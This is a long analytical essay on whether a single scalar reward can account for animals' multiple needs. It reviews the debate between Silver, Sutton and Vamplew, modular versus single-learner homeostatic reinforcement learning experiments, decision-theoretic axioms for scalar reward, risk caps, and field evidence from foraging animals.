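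Silver and colleagues invited the objection by writing that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", but their hypothesis doesn't require the weights to be constant. The reward can depend on the state of the body, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. However, this reply becomes trivial if a defender can add new variables after seeing each choice.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that observes several rewards can learn about all of them, including those it does not currently need, and so adapt almost at once when its priorities change. The rats that suddenly sought out a lever that predicted salt showed this kind of flexibility, but an agent with a single reward could do the same if it remembered which taste the lever predicted.

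### The search for a reward signal in the brain

Vamplew and colleagues doubt that any chemical or region in the brain could carry a global reward. Dopamine, serotonin and oxytocin all affect motivation, but none plausibly represents reward in all goal-directed behaviour. The brain regions most often linked with value don't seem to carry a global reward either, because the values they represent change with context.

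This argument is about mechanism, so an observer could still describe the animal as maximizing one quantity, as with the swimming bacterium. A single reward also doesn't have to exist in one place. In the feature-specific model of dopamine, for example, the usual prediction error exists only as a sum over many neurons. But without an identified signal, neuroscientists have less reason to believe that the brain computes a single reward. The later discovery of a separate dopamine response to threats made one broadcast signal even less plausible.

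They also stress that dopamine is an error signal, not the reward itself. Sutton agrees. He told the psychologist Stephen José Hanson in an interview that "dopamine is not a reward" (AIhub, *What is AI?*, 2021).

The distinction removes one bad argument for a single reward, namely that dopamine is reward and there is only one dopamine, but it is not an argument against a single reward. Calculating a prediction error requires a reward to compare with the prediction, and that reward could be one number or several.

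Vamplew and colleagues' best evidence about learning comes from Byrnes, who divides rapid dopamine signals into three kinds. The first carries reward prediction errors for the animal's general goals, the second carries them for executing movements, and the third trains particular circuits to make correct predictions. From this, they conclude that the brain has several objective functions.

The last kind does not need a reward of its own. A circuit can learn to predict a taste by comparing its prediction with the taste itself, even in an animal with only one reward. Silver and colleagues say that an agent may use other signals from experience to help it maximize reward. The separate errors for movements are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. If the part of the brain that controls a movement learns from a reward that the rest of the brain does not receive, the animal as a whole is not learning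 from one number. The songbird is probably the clearest example, because its song circuit responds to mistakes that produce no response in a neighbouring region. This counts against the version of the hypothesis in which an animal learns everything during its life from one combined reward, though an observer could still describe the bird's behaviour with a single reward.

### If a single signal turned up

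Vamplew and colleagues add that finding a global reward signal would not confirm the hypothesis. They argue that such a signal would be "hard-coded to achieve multiple objectives", because evolution would have built hunger, thirst, the need for company and other drives into it.

This goes too far if it is meant as a defence of vector reward. A single number that depends on several needs is still a scalar reward. If finding such a number in the brain could not count in favour of scalar reward, no finding about the brain could, and the disagreement would then be about whether to call the animal's objective one thing or many.

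The argument is much stronger against the claim that the reward can be simple. Silver and colleagues' most interesting suggestion is that a simple reward, such as one for satiation or collecting pebbles, can produce sophisticated abilities because the world is complicated. But if a squirrel's reward depends on dozens of nutrients, temperature, injury, predators, mates and young, and combines them in the right way, then much of the squirrel's competence comes from a reward that evolution shaped over millions of years. That reward is still one number, but it is not simple, so the squirrel doesn't show how far a simple reward can go.

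Vamplew and colleagues also argue that calling a squirrel a maximizer of "survival" does not explain how its reward works, or how to write a reward that would make another agent behave like a squirrel.

### Several drives from one objective

The answer below is reconstructed from Silver and colleagues' paper, which came before the reply. They did not give this answer themselves.

"Reward is enough" could accommodate the fact that animals have several internal rewards, and its hypothesis arguably predicts them. On this view, selection for a single objective, reproductive success, in a very rich environment helped produce separate drives for food, water and safety. A squirrel can learn that it needs water before thirst kills it, because natural selection has already made thirst unpleasant. Hunger and thirst would then be abilities, like memory and sight, that evolved in the service of one reward.

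Vamplew and colleagues come close to granting this. They acknowledge that evolution's single objective led to organisms with several internal rewards, and that an artificial agent could conceivably construct such rewards for itself. But the agent would have to change its own internal structure, so they think it more practical for designers to build in several objectives from the start. This engineering advice no longer depends on showing that a scalar objective is insufficient.

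The reconstructed answer protects the hypothesis by relying on fitness, which neither Silver's group nor Vamplew's disputes, but it concedes a lot by giving up the claim that an individual animal learns from one reward. It also gives little support to the conjecture about artificial agents. Evolution produced squirrels through the deaths of vast numbers of animals, rather than through one learner improving over a single lifetime, and if Vamplew and colleagues are right, the survivors had several rewards to learn from. Evolution would then show that one objective can be enough for a process that produces learners, but not that one reward is enough for the learner.

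### Later statements

Sutton endorsed part of this answer in the 2021 interview. When Hanson asked why the paper did not explain how an agent builds a model of the world, Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". This fits the paper's distinction between what an agent has to achieve and how it does so. On Sutton's reading, then, finding several learning systems in an animal would not refute the hypothesis.

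Hanson had suggested that a furnace controlled by a thermostat might count as a reward maximizer. Sutton said that homeostasis and reward maximization are alike in some respects but "like opposites" in others. A homeostatic controller drives an error to zero and is told what to do, while a reward maximizer has to find that out. This describes a thermostat well, but animals can both reduce an error and learn how to do so. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the set points are given, but the agent must still learn which actions bring it closer to them.

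Sutton also denied that people really have several goals. Someone may have to choose between an expensive car and a nice home, but Sutton saw both as strategies for getting the same reward. This explanation fits cars better than water, because a person usually wants a car for the sake of something else, whereas a thirsty animal does not seem to want water as a means to anything, even if thirst evolved because it aids survival.

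Hanson then described experiments in which animals pressing a lever for food ignored a bowl of free food nearby. When the lever was locked, they ate some of the free food but soon went back to check the lever. Hanson took this as a sign that rewards have many dimensions. Sutton agreed that reward probably includes intrinsic motivation, so that we value understanding the world separately from food and drink. He asked himself whether reward must then be multi-dimensional and answered, "Maybe, but maybe not". He said he loved the simplicity of a single number and would keep it as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

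This is a reasonable way to choose a starting assumption, but it is not evidence about animals. The free food case does not rule out a single reward, since that reward might include a bonus for working the lever.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who co-wrote the reply, restated its case in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), with a more practical emphasis on aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want. Lecture slides on the original paper from McGill University call it a "thought experiment" and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better title.

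Sutton still treated animals as central in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He called the reward function "arbitrary" and suggested that a squirrel's might involve getting nuts. He said that the reward for animals in general is to avoid pain and acquire pleasure, and he thought there should also be a component for a growing understanding of the environment. These components could still add up to one number, but Sutton did not say how an animal would weigh them.

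## 2022 to 2026: agents with one learner for each need

Experimenters cannot rebuild an animal with only one reward to see whether it copes worse, but they can easily make this kind of comparison with artificial agents. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) trained a monolithic agent, with one learner for all its needs, and a modular agent, with a separate learner for each. The modular agent did better, but the two differed in more than the number of learners.

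### Four needs on a grid

The agents lived on a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. An agent started in the centre and moved one square at a time. It could perceive the amount of each resource in the 3 × 3 block around it and the levels of its four internal variables, but not its position on the grid. Each variable rose by the amount of its resource on the square the agent moved to, and fell by 0.004 at every step. The resources never ran out, so an agent could keep one variable high by staying in a corner, but the other three would fall. Every variable had a set point of 5 and started at 0.5. Training was a single run of 30,000 steps, so the agents had to learn while their variables were falling.

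Both agents used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the return from each available action (its Q-value). The monolithic agent had one network, and its reward was the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's drive function, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four networks, each with the same inputs as the monolithic agent's network but a reward that depended on only one variable. With these exponents, a module's drive is the square of its variable's distance from the set point. The modular agent added up the four networks' Q-values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

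Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. They checked that the monolithic agent could do the task, and it brought its variables close to a range of set points. They then tuned the monolithic agent's settings, including the discount factor, and used the best ones for both agents. The best discount factor was 0.5, which is so low that a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value.

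The first comparison varied how long the agents explored. Designers usually make a new learner act at random and then reduce the randomness, so that it does not settle too early on a poor strategy. Here the share of random moves fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, over a period that ranged from a single step to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with any of them. With a single step, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

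In the second comparison, averaged over 50 runs, the modular agent stabilized its variables sooner than the monolithic agent, which overshot the set points. At step 15,000, the experimenters tested how the agents coped with a sudden change by fixing one variable at 20, a level the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three variables stable, while the monolithic agent's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

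*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by Dulberg and colleagues, extended the work with simulations in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without extra randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept regulating their variables well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

### Two explanations for the advantage

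The first explanation is that separate learners make each other explore. When thirst dominates, the water learner steers the agent to water, and the food learner learns from what the agent encounters on the way, even though it would not have chosen that trip. But an agent with a single learner also visits different places as its needs change, so having several needs cannot be the whole explanation. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the learners' preferred actions matters.

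The second explanation is that each module has a simpler problem to solve. With five needs at ten levels each, a single learner must handle 100,000 combinations per location, whereas five learners that each track one need handle only 50 levels between them. The modules in the 2022 experiment received the levels of all four variables, so they had to learn which ones to ignore, but that may be easier for a neural network than learning how all four interact.

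One could separate the two explanations by training a monolithic agent on a recording of everything the modular agent did and experienced. If the monolithic agent then regulated its variables equally well, the modular agent's advantage would come from exploration. If it still did worse, efficient representation would be the better explanation.

### Two agents with different rewards

Both explanations leave out a difference in the rewards. The modules' rewards add up to the fall in total drive, which is the sum of the squared deviations from the set points. The monolithic agent's reward is also the fall in its drive, but that drive is the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. The two drives can rank the same bodily states differently. If two variables are each 3 units from their set points, the modular agent's total drive is 9 + 9 = 18 and the monolithic agent's is √(81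 + 81) = 12.7. If one variable is 4 units away and the other is at its set point, both drives are 16. From the same starting point, the modular agent therefore gets more total reward for reaching the second state, while the monolithic agent gets more for reaching the first.

Dulberg and colleagues scored the agents by a third measure, the sum of the absolute deviations. This sum is 6 for the first state and 4 for the second, so in this case it agrees with the modular agent's reward.

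The difference matters most when one variable is stuck at 20, which is 15 units from its set point. Suppose the agent then reduces a second variable's deviation from 2 to 1 while the remaining two are at their set points. The second variable's module gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, regardless of the first variable. The monolithic agent would also get 3 if the first variable were at its set point, but with that variable stuck it gets √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03, which is 90 times smaller.

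A smaller reward does not necessarily change the best strategy, but it gives the network a much weaker signal to learn from. Some of the monolithic agent's trouble may therefore have come from the drive function rather than from having only one learner. With m = 1, the needs would not have interacted, and the stuck variable would not have weakened the reward for the others. This makes the 2022 robustness test poor evidence that several learners are better than one.

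### Why adding values can go wrong

The modular agent's design came from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). In Q-decomposition, each subagent learns Q-values from its own reward, and a central arbitrator chooses the action with the highest total Q-value. Russell and Zimdars showed that the result depends on how the subagents learn.

One method, Sarsa, updates an action's value using the action that the whole agent takes next. For need i, the error is

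rᵢ + γQᵢ(next state, next action) − Qᵢ(current state, current action)

The sum of these errors across all needs is the ordinary Sarsa error for the total reward. An agent with separate Sarsa learners therefore optimizes the summed reward, even though no part of it receives the sum. Russell and Zimdars found that such an agent reaches the best overall policy.

Q-learning, which Dulberg and colleagues used, replaces the value of the next action with the highest value available in the next state:

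rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(next state) − Qᵢ(current state, current action)

Each learner is now trained as if it will control the agent from the next step onwards. This cannot be true of all the learners, because the agent can take only one action at a time.

For example, a hungry and thirsty animal comes to a fork. The left path leads to a second fork, where the animal can get either 10 units of food or 10 units of water, but not both. The right path leads to 6 units of each. There is no discounting, and a unit of food is worth as much as a unit of water.

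| First turn | Food learner's value | Water learner's value | Total | Most the animal can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The animal goes left because the food learner values the left path as if the animal will choose food at the second fork, and the water learner values it as if the animal will choose water. With Sarsa, both would learn from what the animal actually did at that fork. If it always chose food, the left path would be worth 10 to the food learner and 0 to the water learner, and the animal would learn to go right.

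Q-learning can leave an agent stuck when each need has its own learner. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that can pursue either of two goals or wait, where reaching one goal ends the task. Suppose food is worth 10, water is worth 8 and the discount factor is 0.9. The two learners together value waiting at 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 16.2, because each learner's estimate assumes that the agent will pursue that learner's goal at the next step. The agent therefore waits, faces the same values again and never eats or drinks. Unlike Buridan's ass, it does not face a tie, so a little randomness would not solve the problem.

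With these rewards, the agent gets stuck only if the discount factor is above 10/18, or about 0.56. In a similar example with three pieces of fruit in a maze, the threshold is 0.5. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the monolithic agent, but it may also have kept the modular agent from getting stuck.

Laroche and colleagues found the same problem in the game Pac-Boy, in which an agent collects fruit in a maze while two ghosts wander. The agent earns 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 if a ghost touches it. The researchers gave it a separate learner for each of the 75 places where fruit could appear. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4, it played almost perfectly, and far better than a single deep Q-network.

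Their own solution was to have each learner predict what the whole agent would do next. They proved that this leads to the best overall policy if every learner has full information about the situation. In Pac-Boy the learners had only partial information, but the agent still played almost perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9.

These results are good evidence that separate learners can be better at maximizing a single reward, because the game has only one score and splitting it among many learners helped the agent earn more of it. In a smaller test, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples of correct values for collecting fruit on a 5 × 5 grid. Some networks learned the true best return, and others learned the sum of the values each piece of fruit would have by itself. The true return would have led to better choices if a network could learn it perfectly, but the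 sum was easier to learn and led to better choices in practice. A network that learned a separate value for each piece of fruit improved faster still. This supports the explanation based on efficient representation.

### When priorities change

Sarsa avoids the overestimates but has a different weakness, which Mahajan and Seymour (2025) demonstrate in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*. Its learners learn only what happens under the agent's current behaviour. If the animal at the second fork is thirsty for a long time and always chooses water, its food learner comes to predict no food on the left path. When the animal later gets hungry, it has to discover the food again. The basic version of the reward bases model has the same weakness.

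Mahajan and Seymour proposed soft Q-learning, in which the agent pays a penalty for departing from its default behaviour and each learner uses a smoothed version of the maximum. They tested it in a four-room grid world with three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. An agent with separate soft Q-learners earned more reward than the alternatives, including separate Sarsa learners. Separate learners using ordinary Q-learning did best only when their randomness decreased on a schedule, whereas the schedule had hardly mattered in the 2022 experiment.

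Their guarantee of optimal behaviour applies to a different objective from a weighted sum. For two needs, it combines the rewards as

τ log(w₁e^(r₁/τ) + w₂e^(r₂/τ))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the priorities of the two needs, and τ (tau) controls the smoothing. With equal priorities and τ = 1, rewards of 4 and 0 combine to about 3.3, while rewards of 2 and 2 combine to 2. A weighted sum would give 2 in both cases. The agent prefers a large reward for one need to a moderate reward for each, which is wrong for an animal that needs both at once. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that the method can fit human behaviour poorly when people are explicitly maximizing a weighted sum.

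### One learner with several needs

Other researchers have trained single learners to regulate several needs in more realistic bodies. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) aimed to extend homeostatic reinforcement learning from small problems to rich sensory input and continuous movement. In a later review, Yoshida and colleagues report that simulated agents learn to move their whole bodies as a side effect of having to fetch what they need, and they describe real-world robots as a potential application.

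*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of long-term behaviour. The simulated animal had four legs and eight joints, and lived in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. It needed two nutrients. Each ball raised the level of one nutrient by 0.1, and both levels fell slowly with time. The animal died if either level went more than 1 unit above or below its set point.

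One neural network set the forces on all eight joints 20 times a second. Its reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set points, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The reward had no term for walking or looking for food.

Yoshida and colleagues then compared the agent's diet with patterns biologists have found in real animals. An animal whose only food contains too much of one nutrient and too little of another has to compromise, and different species compromise differently. For example, an animal might ideally eat 10 units of each nutrient but have only food that contains two units of the red nutrient for every unit of the blue one.

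| Feeding rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten | How the animal compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | It gets as close as possible to the ideal diet |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | Its excess of red equals its shortage of blue |
| No interaction | 20 | 10 | It eats enough blue and ignores the excess of red |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward but different metabolisms. Animals that stored the two nutrients separately followed the closest-distance rule. Those that used an excess of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other followed the equal-distance rule, and those that discarded one nutrient immediately followed the no-interaction rule. Changing the weight of each nutrient in an animal's motivation also changed its long-term diet.

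This shows that one learner with one reward can balance two needs over a long period while learning to walk. It is weaker evidence about why species differ, because the modellers built a suitable metabolism into each animal. A squared distance also adds a separate term for each need, so the modellers could have split this homeostatic reward exactly between two separate learners.

The continuous-time models also use a single learner. Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent fatigue in addition to other needs, so it had to rest and could not act when exhausted. It did not know in advance how its body worked, but it learned behavior that helped it survive. An earlier model by Konidaris and Barto had assigned priorities to the needs, but Laurencon and colleagues chose not to because their agent could learn for itself which resources were scarce. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic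 Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* describes a single learner that found two resources in an unknown environment and kept both needs in balance.

Agents with a single objective can also plan ahead. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, agents that minimized one combined cost for unmet needs and movement did so when resources were sparse. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) links one agent's internal state to another's to encourage helpful behaviour.

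These studies show that an agent can regulate several needs without a modular design, but their tasks differ from Dulberg and colleagues' grid, so they do not show that a monolithic agent is as good as a modular one. A monolithic agent with a memory might compete better in a changing world. Yoshida (2025) suggests that an agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could work out from its bodily sensations which actions have recently helped and adapt to a change without retraining. The experiment used a simple task in which the agent had to keep its body stable while the effects of its choices changed. The single network in the 2022 grid was feedforward, so it had no such memory.

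### Separating the learner from the objective

Dulberg and colleagues tested a single learner with an interacting drive and separate learners with a summed drive. A fairer experiment would vary the number of learners and the reward independently. The most useful addition would be a single learner whose reward is the fall in the sum of squared deviations, which is what the modules' rewards add up to. The modular agent's advantage would have come from the reward if this learner did as well, and from using separate learners if it did as badly as the original monolithic agent.

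A designer could also combine separate learners with an interacting drive by updating the variables one at a time and crediting each learner with the fall in total drive that its variable caused. The shares would add up to the monolithic agent's reward, but each learner's share would depend on the order of the updates.

Each agent would also need its own best settings, including its discount factor, since settings that suit one may make another perform worse. The experimenters should compare Q-learning and Sarsa, because separate Q-learners can fail to learn the best policy for their summed reward no matter how long they train.

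A second experiment could remove learning. On a grid with two needs and a few levels of each, a computer can calculate the exact best policy for each reward by working backwards, as McNamara and Houston did for birds. The experimenters could then compare how long each policy keeps the agent alive, a test that favours neither formula. If the summed reward's policy kept the agent alive longer, the summed reward would be the better objective, at least in that environment. If the two policies did equally well, any advantage of separate learners over a single one would have to come from how they learn.

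## 2023 to 2026: can needs with limits be written as one reward?

A single reward can guide an animal with several needs only if it captures the right balance between them. As in the example of the three patches of ground, a weighted sum may be unable to favour a balanced option, though other rules that yield a single number can. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in a concave part of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one need without doing worse on another.

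Minimizing the sum of the squared deficits does favour balance. Suppose an animal is 10 units short of food and 10 short of water, and it can restore (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). No choice of weights gives (4, 4) the highest weighted sum. But (4, 4) leaves the animal only 6 units short of each, so the squared deficits add up to 36 + 36 = 72, compared with 0 + 100 = 100 for either of the other options.

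*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers rules that rank policies by the expected return for each objective, and proves that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't apply to squared deficits, because they depend on what actually happens to the animal rather than on averages. For example, an animal that is 10 units short on each of two needs could toss a coin to decide which one to restore fully. On average it would restore 5 units of each, which is more than if it restored 4 units of each for certain. But after either toss it would still be 10 units short on one need, so the sum of squared deficits would always be 100, compared with 72 for the certain option. An agent that can sense its own deficits can receive this sum as an ordinary penalty.

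Skalse and Abate also set a demanding standard by requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. They chose it because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. If the reward only has to make one policy the best, and that policy takes a fixed action in each state, a suitable reward always exists.

### Five conditions for a single reward

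Bowling and colleagues showed that a single reward can express preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions), and between gambles over histories, exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | How an animal could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two outcomes, the animal prefers one or is indifferent | It has no view at all on whether a meal is better than a safe place to sleep |
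| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | It prefers food to water, water to sleep, and sleep to food |
| Independence | Mixing two outcomes with the same third outcome, at the same odds, does not change which is preferred | It prefers food to water, but would rather toss a coin for water or sleep than for food or sleep |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | It refuses any chance of death, however small, for any amount of food |
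| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that experience | A meal halves the value of the next meal but not of the next drink |

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the expected discounted sum of some reward ranks outcomes the same way. This reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor may vary between experiences. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. They are enough to give each whole history a single number, but with these alone, the reward at each step might depend on everything that happened before.

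The theorem does not show whether any animal satisfies the axioms. Hunger and thirst appear to break the last axiom because no single factor fits both food and water after a meal, as the table shows. But the problem disappears if the animal's observations include its current hunger and thirst, since the reward can then depend on them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent "stock augmented" methods that suit goals such as keeping a total within a range, which is close to what homeostasis requires.

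### A cap on risk

Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) use these axioms in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* to argue that no single reward can represent an animal's needs. They accept that having many drives does not prove this, because a drive function like Keramati and Gutkin's can combine them into one number. They also accept that the animal's state can account for priorities that change with context.

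They object that needs have limits. An animal dies if its temperature, water or energy goes too far from normal, so they regard a need as a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximize. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Computer scientists call this a constrained problem, in which an agent maximizes one expected return while keeping others above or below a threshold.

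Suppose an animal can stay in its burrow, which brings no food and no risk, or forage, which brings 10 units of food and a 2 per cent risk of death. The animal will accept a risk of at most 1 per cent. Foraging exceeds this limit, so the animal prefers to stay. If it tosses a coin and forages only on heads, it gets 5 units of food on average at a 1 per cent risk. That is within the limit, so the animal prefers the coin toss to staying.

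These preferences violate independence and continuity. Under independence, an animal that prefers staying to foraging should keep that preference when each option is mixed half and half with staying. The first mix is just staying and the second is the coin toss, so the animal should prefer staying to the coin toss, but it prefers the coin toss. Because the animal ranks staying between the coin toss and foraging, continuity requires some gamble between those two to be exactly as good as staying. No such gamble exists, because every gamble between them carries more than a 1 per cent risk.

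One might hope to replace the cap with a price, by subtracting a penalty from the food for each percentage point of risk.

| Plan | Food | Risk | Score with a penalty of 4 | Score with a penalty of 5 | Score with a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 1% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Forage | 10 | 2% | 2 | 0 | −2 |

With a penalty below 5, the animal should always forage, and with a penalty above 5 it should always stay. At exactly 5 all three plans tie, so the animal has no reason to choose the coin toss over the other two. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right penalty solves such problems the "scalarization fallacy". *ReLOAD* (2023) adds that a fixed penalty can work when the cap is extreme. For instance, a cap of 2 per cent would let the animal forage all the time, and any penalty below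 5 would produce the same behaviour.

Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that no single reward can represent a cap on expected risk. But in their closing discussion they attribute the failure of independence to preferences that shift with context and internal state, although they had earlier accepted that the state can account for such shifts. They also cite Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents as evidence for keeping objectives separate. The modules' rewards add up to a single reward, so the agents' success is not evidence that a single reward cannot express the agents' goal.

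### Lethal limits without a cap

The argument infers a cap on expected risk from the existence of lethal limits, which doesn't follow. A lethal limit applies to what happens in an animal's life, whereas the cap applies to an average over lives the animal might have had. A reward can represent a lethal limit by treating death as a state in which all reward ends.

Suppose the rest of an animal's life is worth 100, and 10 units of food would add 5 if the animal is hungry and 1 if it is well fed. Staying is worth 100 in either case. Foraging is worth 0.98 × 105 = 102.9 to the hungry animal and 0.98 × 101, or about 99, to the well-fed one, so only the hungry animal should forage. The coin toss is worth the average of staying and foraging, as independence requires, so it is never better than both.

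A single reward for needs with lethal limits has to make staying alive worth more than dying. If an agent's only reward were a penalty for its deficits, and death ended the penalties, the agent would do best to die quickly. A reward for each moment alive can prevent this. Lethal limits therefore rule out some simple rewards but still allow a single reward.

A cap on risk can also work badly when an animal is about to starve. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of starving if it stays in the burrow and a 2 per cent chance of dying if it forages. A 1 per cent cap on the risk of predation would keep it in the burrow. If the cap covers every cause of death, both options exceed it, and the animal needs another rule. In Skalse and Abate's version of a constrained goal, it would choose the option with the lower risk, so it would be minimizing a single quantity, its chance of death.

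Biologists have built models in which the objective is survival. The model animal in *Fatness and fitness* dies if its energy reserves reach zero, and foraging more actively brings both more food and more attacks by predators. It chooses between foraging and resting to minimize its mortality rate. In *Trust your gut*, the best strategy is likewise the one that maximizes survival when an animal can die of starvation or predation. In both models, the best choice depends on the animal's reserves, as it does in older models of small birds that calculate survival by dynamic programming. Neither model needs a separate cap on risk.

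The coin toss raises another difficulty, because heads leaves the animal facing a 2 per cent risk, which is above its cap. If it applied the cap again then, it would go back to its burrow, so it has to judge its plan by the risk before the toss and then stick to it. Natural selection could perhaps favour animals that do this, but the existence of a lethal limit is no reason to expect that it would.

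### How animals respond to danger

If animals trade risk against need, hungrier ones should accept more danger. If they instead obey a fixed cap on danger, the danger they accept may rise with hunger at first but should stop rising at the cap.

In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, Poon and Crampton (2026) studied the sand knifefish, a small Amazonian fish that spends the day buried in sand and feeds at night. It mostly stays buried in bright moonlight, when herons and other predators that hunt by sight could find it. Of 59 wild fish caught on bright nights, 28 had food in their stomachs, and these were mainly fish in poor condition (light for their length). On dark nights, a fish's condition did not predict how full its stomach was.

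In the laboratory, Poon and Crampton recreated the cycle of moonlight and fed some fish only 20 per cent of the food they could eat. They could tell when a fish had left the sand from the rate of its electric pulses. At the last full moon, adults in above-average condition spent little or no time outside. The statistical model predicted about 26 minutes outside for an adult in poorer condition than 97 per cent of wild fish, and 57 minutes for the thinnest adult, which weighed about a third less than normal for its length. On moonless nights, condition made no detectable difference to time outside, so the thin fish were not simply more active.

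Juveniles showed no such relationship at full moon. Poon and Crampton had predicted this because adults breed in only one season, at the end of a two-year life, and have little time to regain weight before it, while juveniles can wait. The result fits a trade-off between present danger and future offspring better than a fixed cap on risk. However, the adults had been on restricted food for about five months and the juveniles for only about two, which may partly explain the difference. Poon and Crampton also cite a meta-analysis in which condition commonly affected risk-taking more in juveniles than in adults.

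Other species behave similarly. Poon and Crampton cite evidence that scorpions in poor condition forage more in moonlight and that underfed goldfish take more risks near an egret. The review *The ecology of human fear* describes squirrels that carry food back to safety in a tree when the tree is close but sometimes eat on the spot when it is not. They seem more willing to make a small sacrifice for safety than a large one.

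The way animals gamble over food also suggests that they respond to the threat of starvation. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* describes an experiment by Caraco and colleagues in which birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between constant and variable amounts of food. The birds' energy budgets determined whether they avoided the variable option or preferred it. An animal that will starve on the constant amount has good reason to gamble, and a reward that ends at death can express this.

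None of these experiments rules out a cap. The knifefish may all have stayed below one, and in Poon and Crampton's statistical model, time outside rises exponentially as condition falls, so its curve could not have levelled off. Poon and Crampton also didn't measure the risk of death, and there were no predators in the tanks. Time spent in apparent danger can be a poor predictor of death. In *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, birds that foraged more also resumed feeding sooner after signs of a predator, but neither habit was correlated with survival over the year.

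The cap could also rise with hunger, but it would then be hard to tell apart from a trade. Coming out for part of the night does not distinguish a cap from a trade either, although it may look like the coin toss. If each meal is worth less than the one before, an animal maximizing a single reward would also feed for a while and then hide.

A better experiment would vary the food and the danger separately. If the experimenter doubles the food in the dangerous place, an animal that trades food against risk may accept more danger, but an animal at its cap should not. The experimenter would need to test animals at several levels of hunger to make sure that some had reached the cap, if there is one. For now, the evidence favours a trade, and Hamidi and Deacon offer no behavioural evidence of a cap.

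### Needs that always come first

Strict priority could also keep a need from being traded. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies goals in which an agent compares options by safety first and considers other rewards only to break ties. An animal with such a goal would prefer staying to the coin toss, and the coin toss to foraging, however much food foraging brought.

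This ordering satisfies independence but breaks continuity, because no amount of food can compensate for even a tiny chance of death. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such goals need a reward with at least two components. They also show that, under a standard assumption about discounting, an agent with such a goal never needs to choose actions at random, while an agent with a cap on risk may need to. Strict priority is therefore a smaller departure from scalar reward than a cap.

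If the amounts come in whole units and are certain, a single number can still represent strict priority. Suppose water always comes before food and the animal never gets more than 99 units of food. The score 100 × water + food then ranks every option correctly, because one unit of water adds more to the score than all the food the animal could get. This score fails for gambles. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a unit of water adds only 0.1 to the score, less than a single unit of food, but under strict priority the animal should choose the chance of water. A larger weight on water would fix this case, but any fixed weight fails when the chance of water is small enough.

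For the same reason, experiments can refute strict priority but cannot prove it. An animal that gives up water for enough food does not give water strict priority, but an animal that never does so in any test may just give water a very large weight.

The behaviour of animals in danger is evidence that avoiding predators does not take strict priority. An animal that always put this first would stay buried under a full moon rather than come out to feed. The squirrels would carry their food to the tree from any distance, unless the longer trip was more dangerous. An animal might still give strict priority to avoiding death from any cause, including starvation. But every option carries some risk of death, and two risks are rarely equal, so food would almost never be needed to break a tie. In practice, such an animal would maximize one number, its chance of survival.

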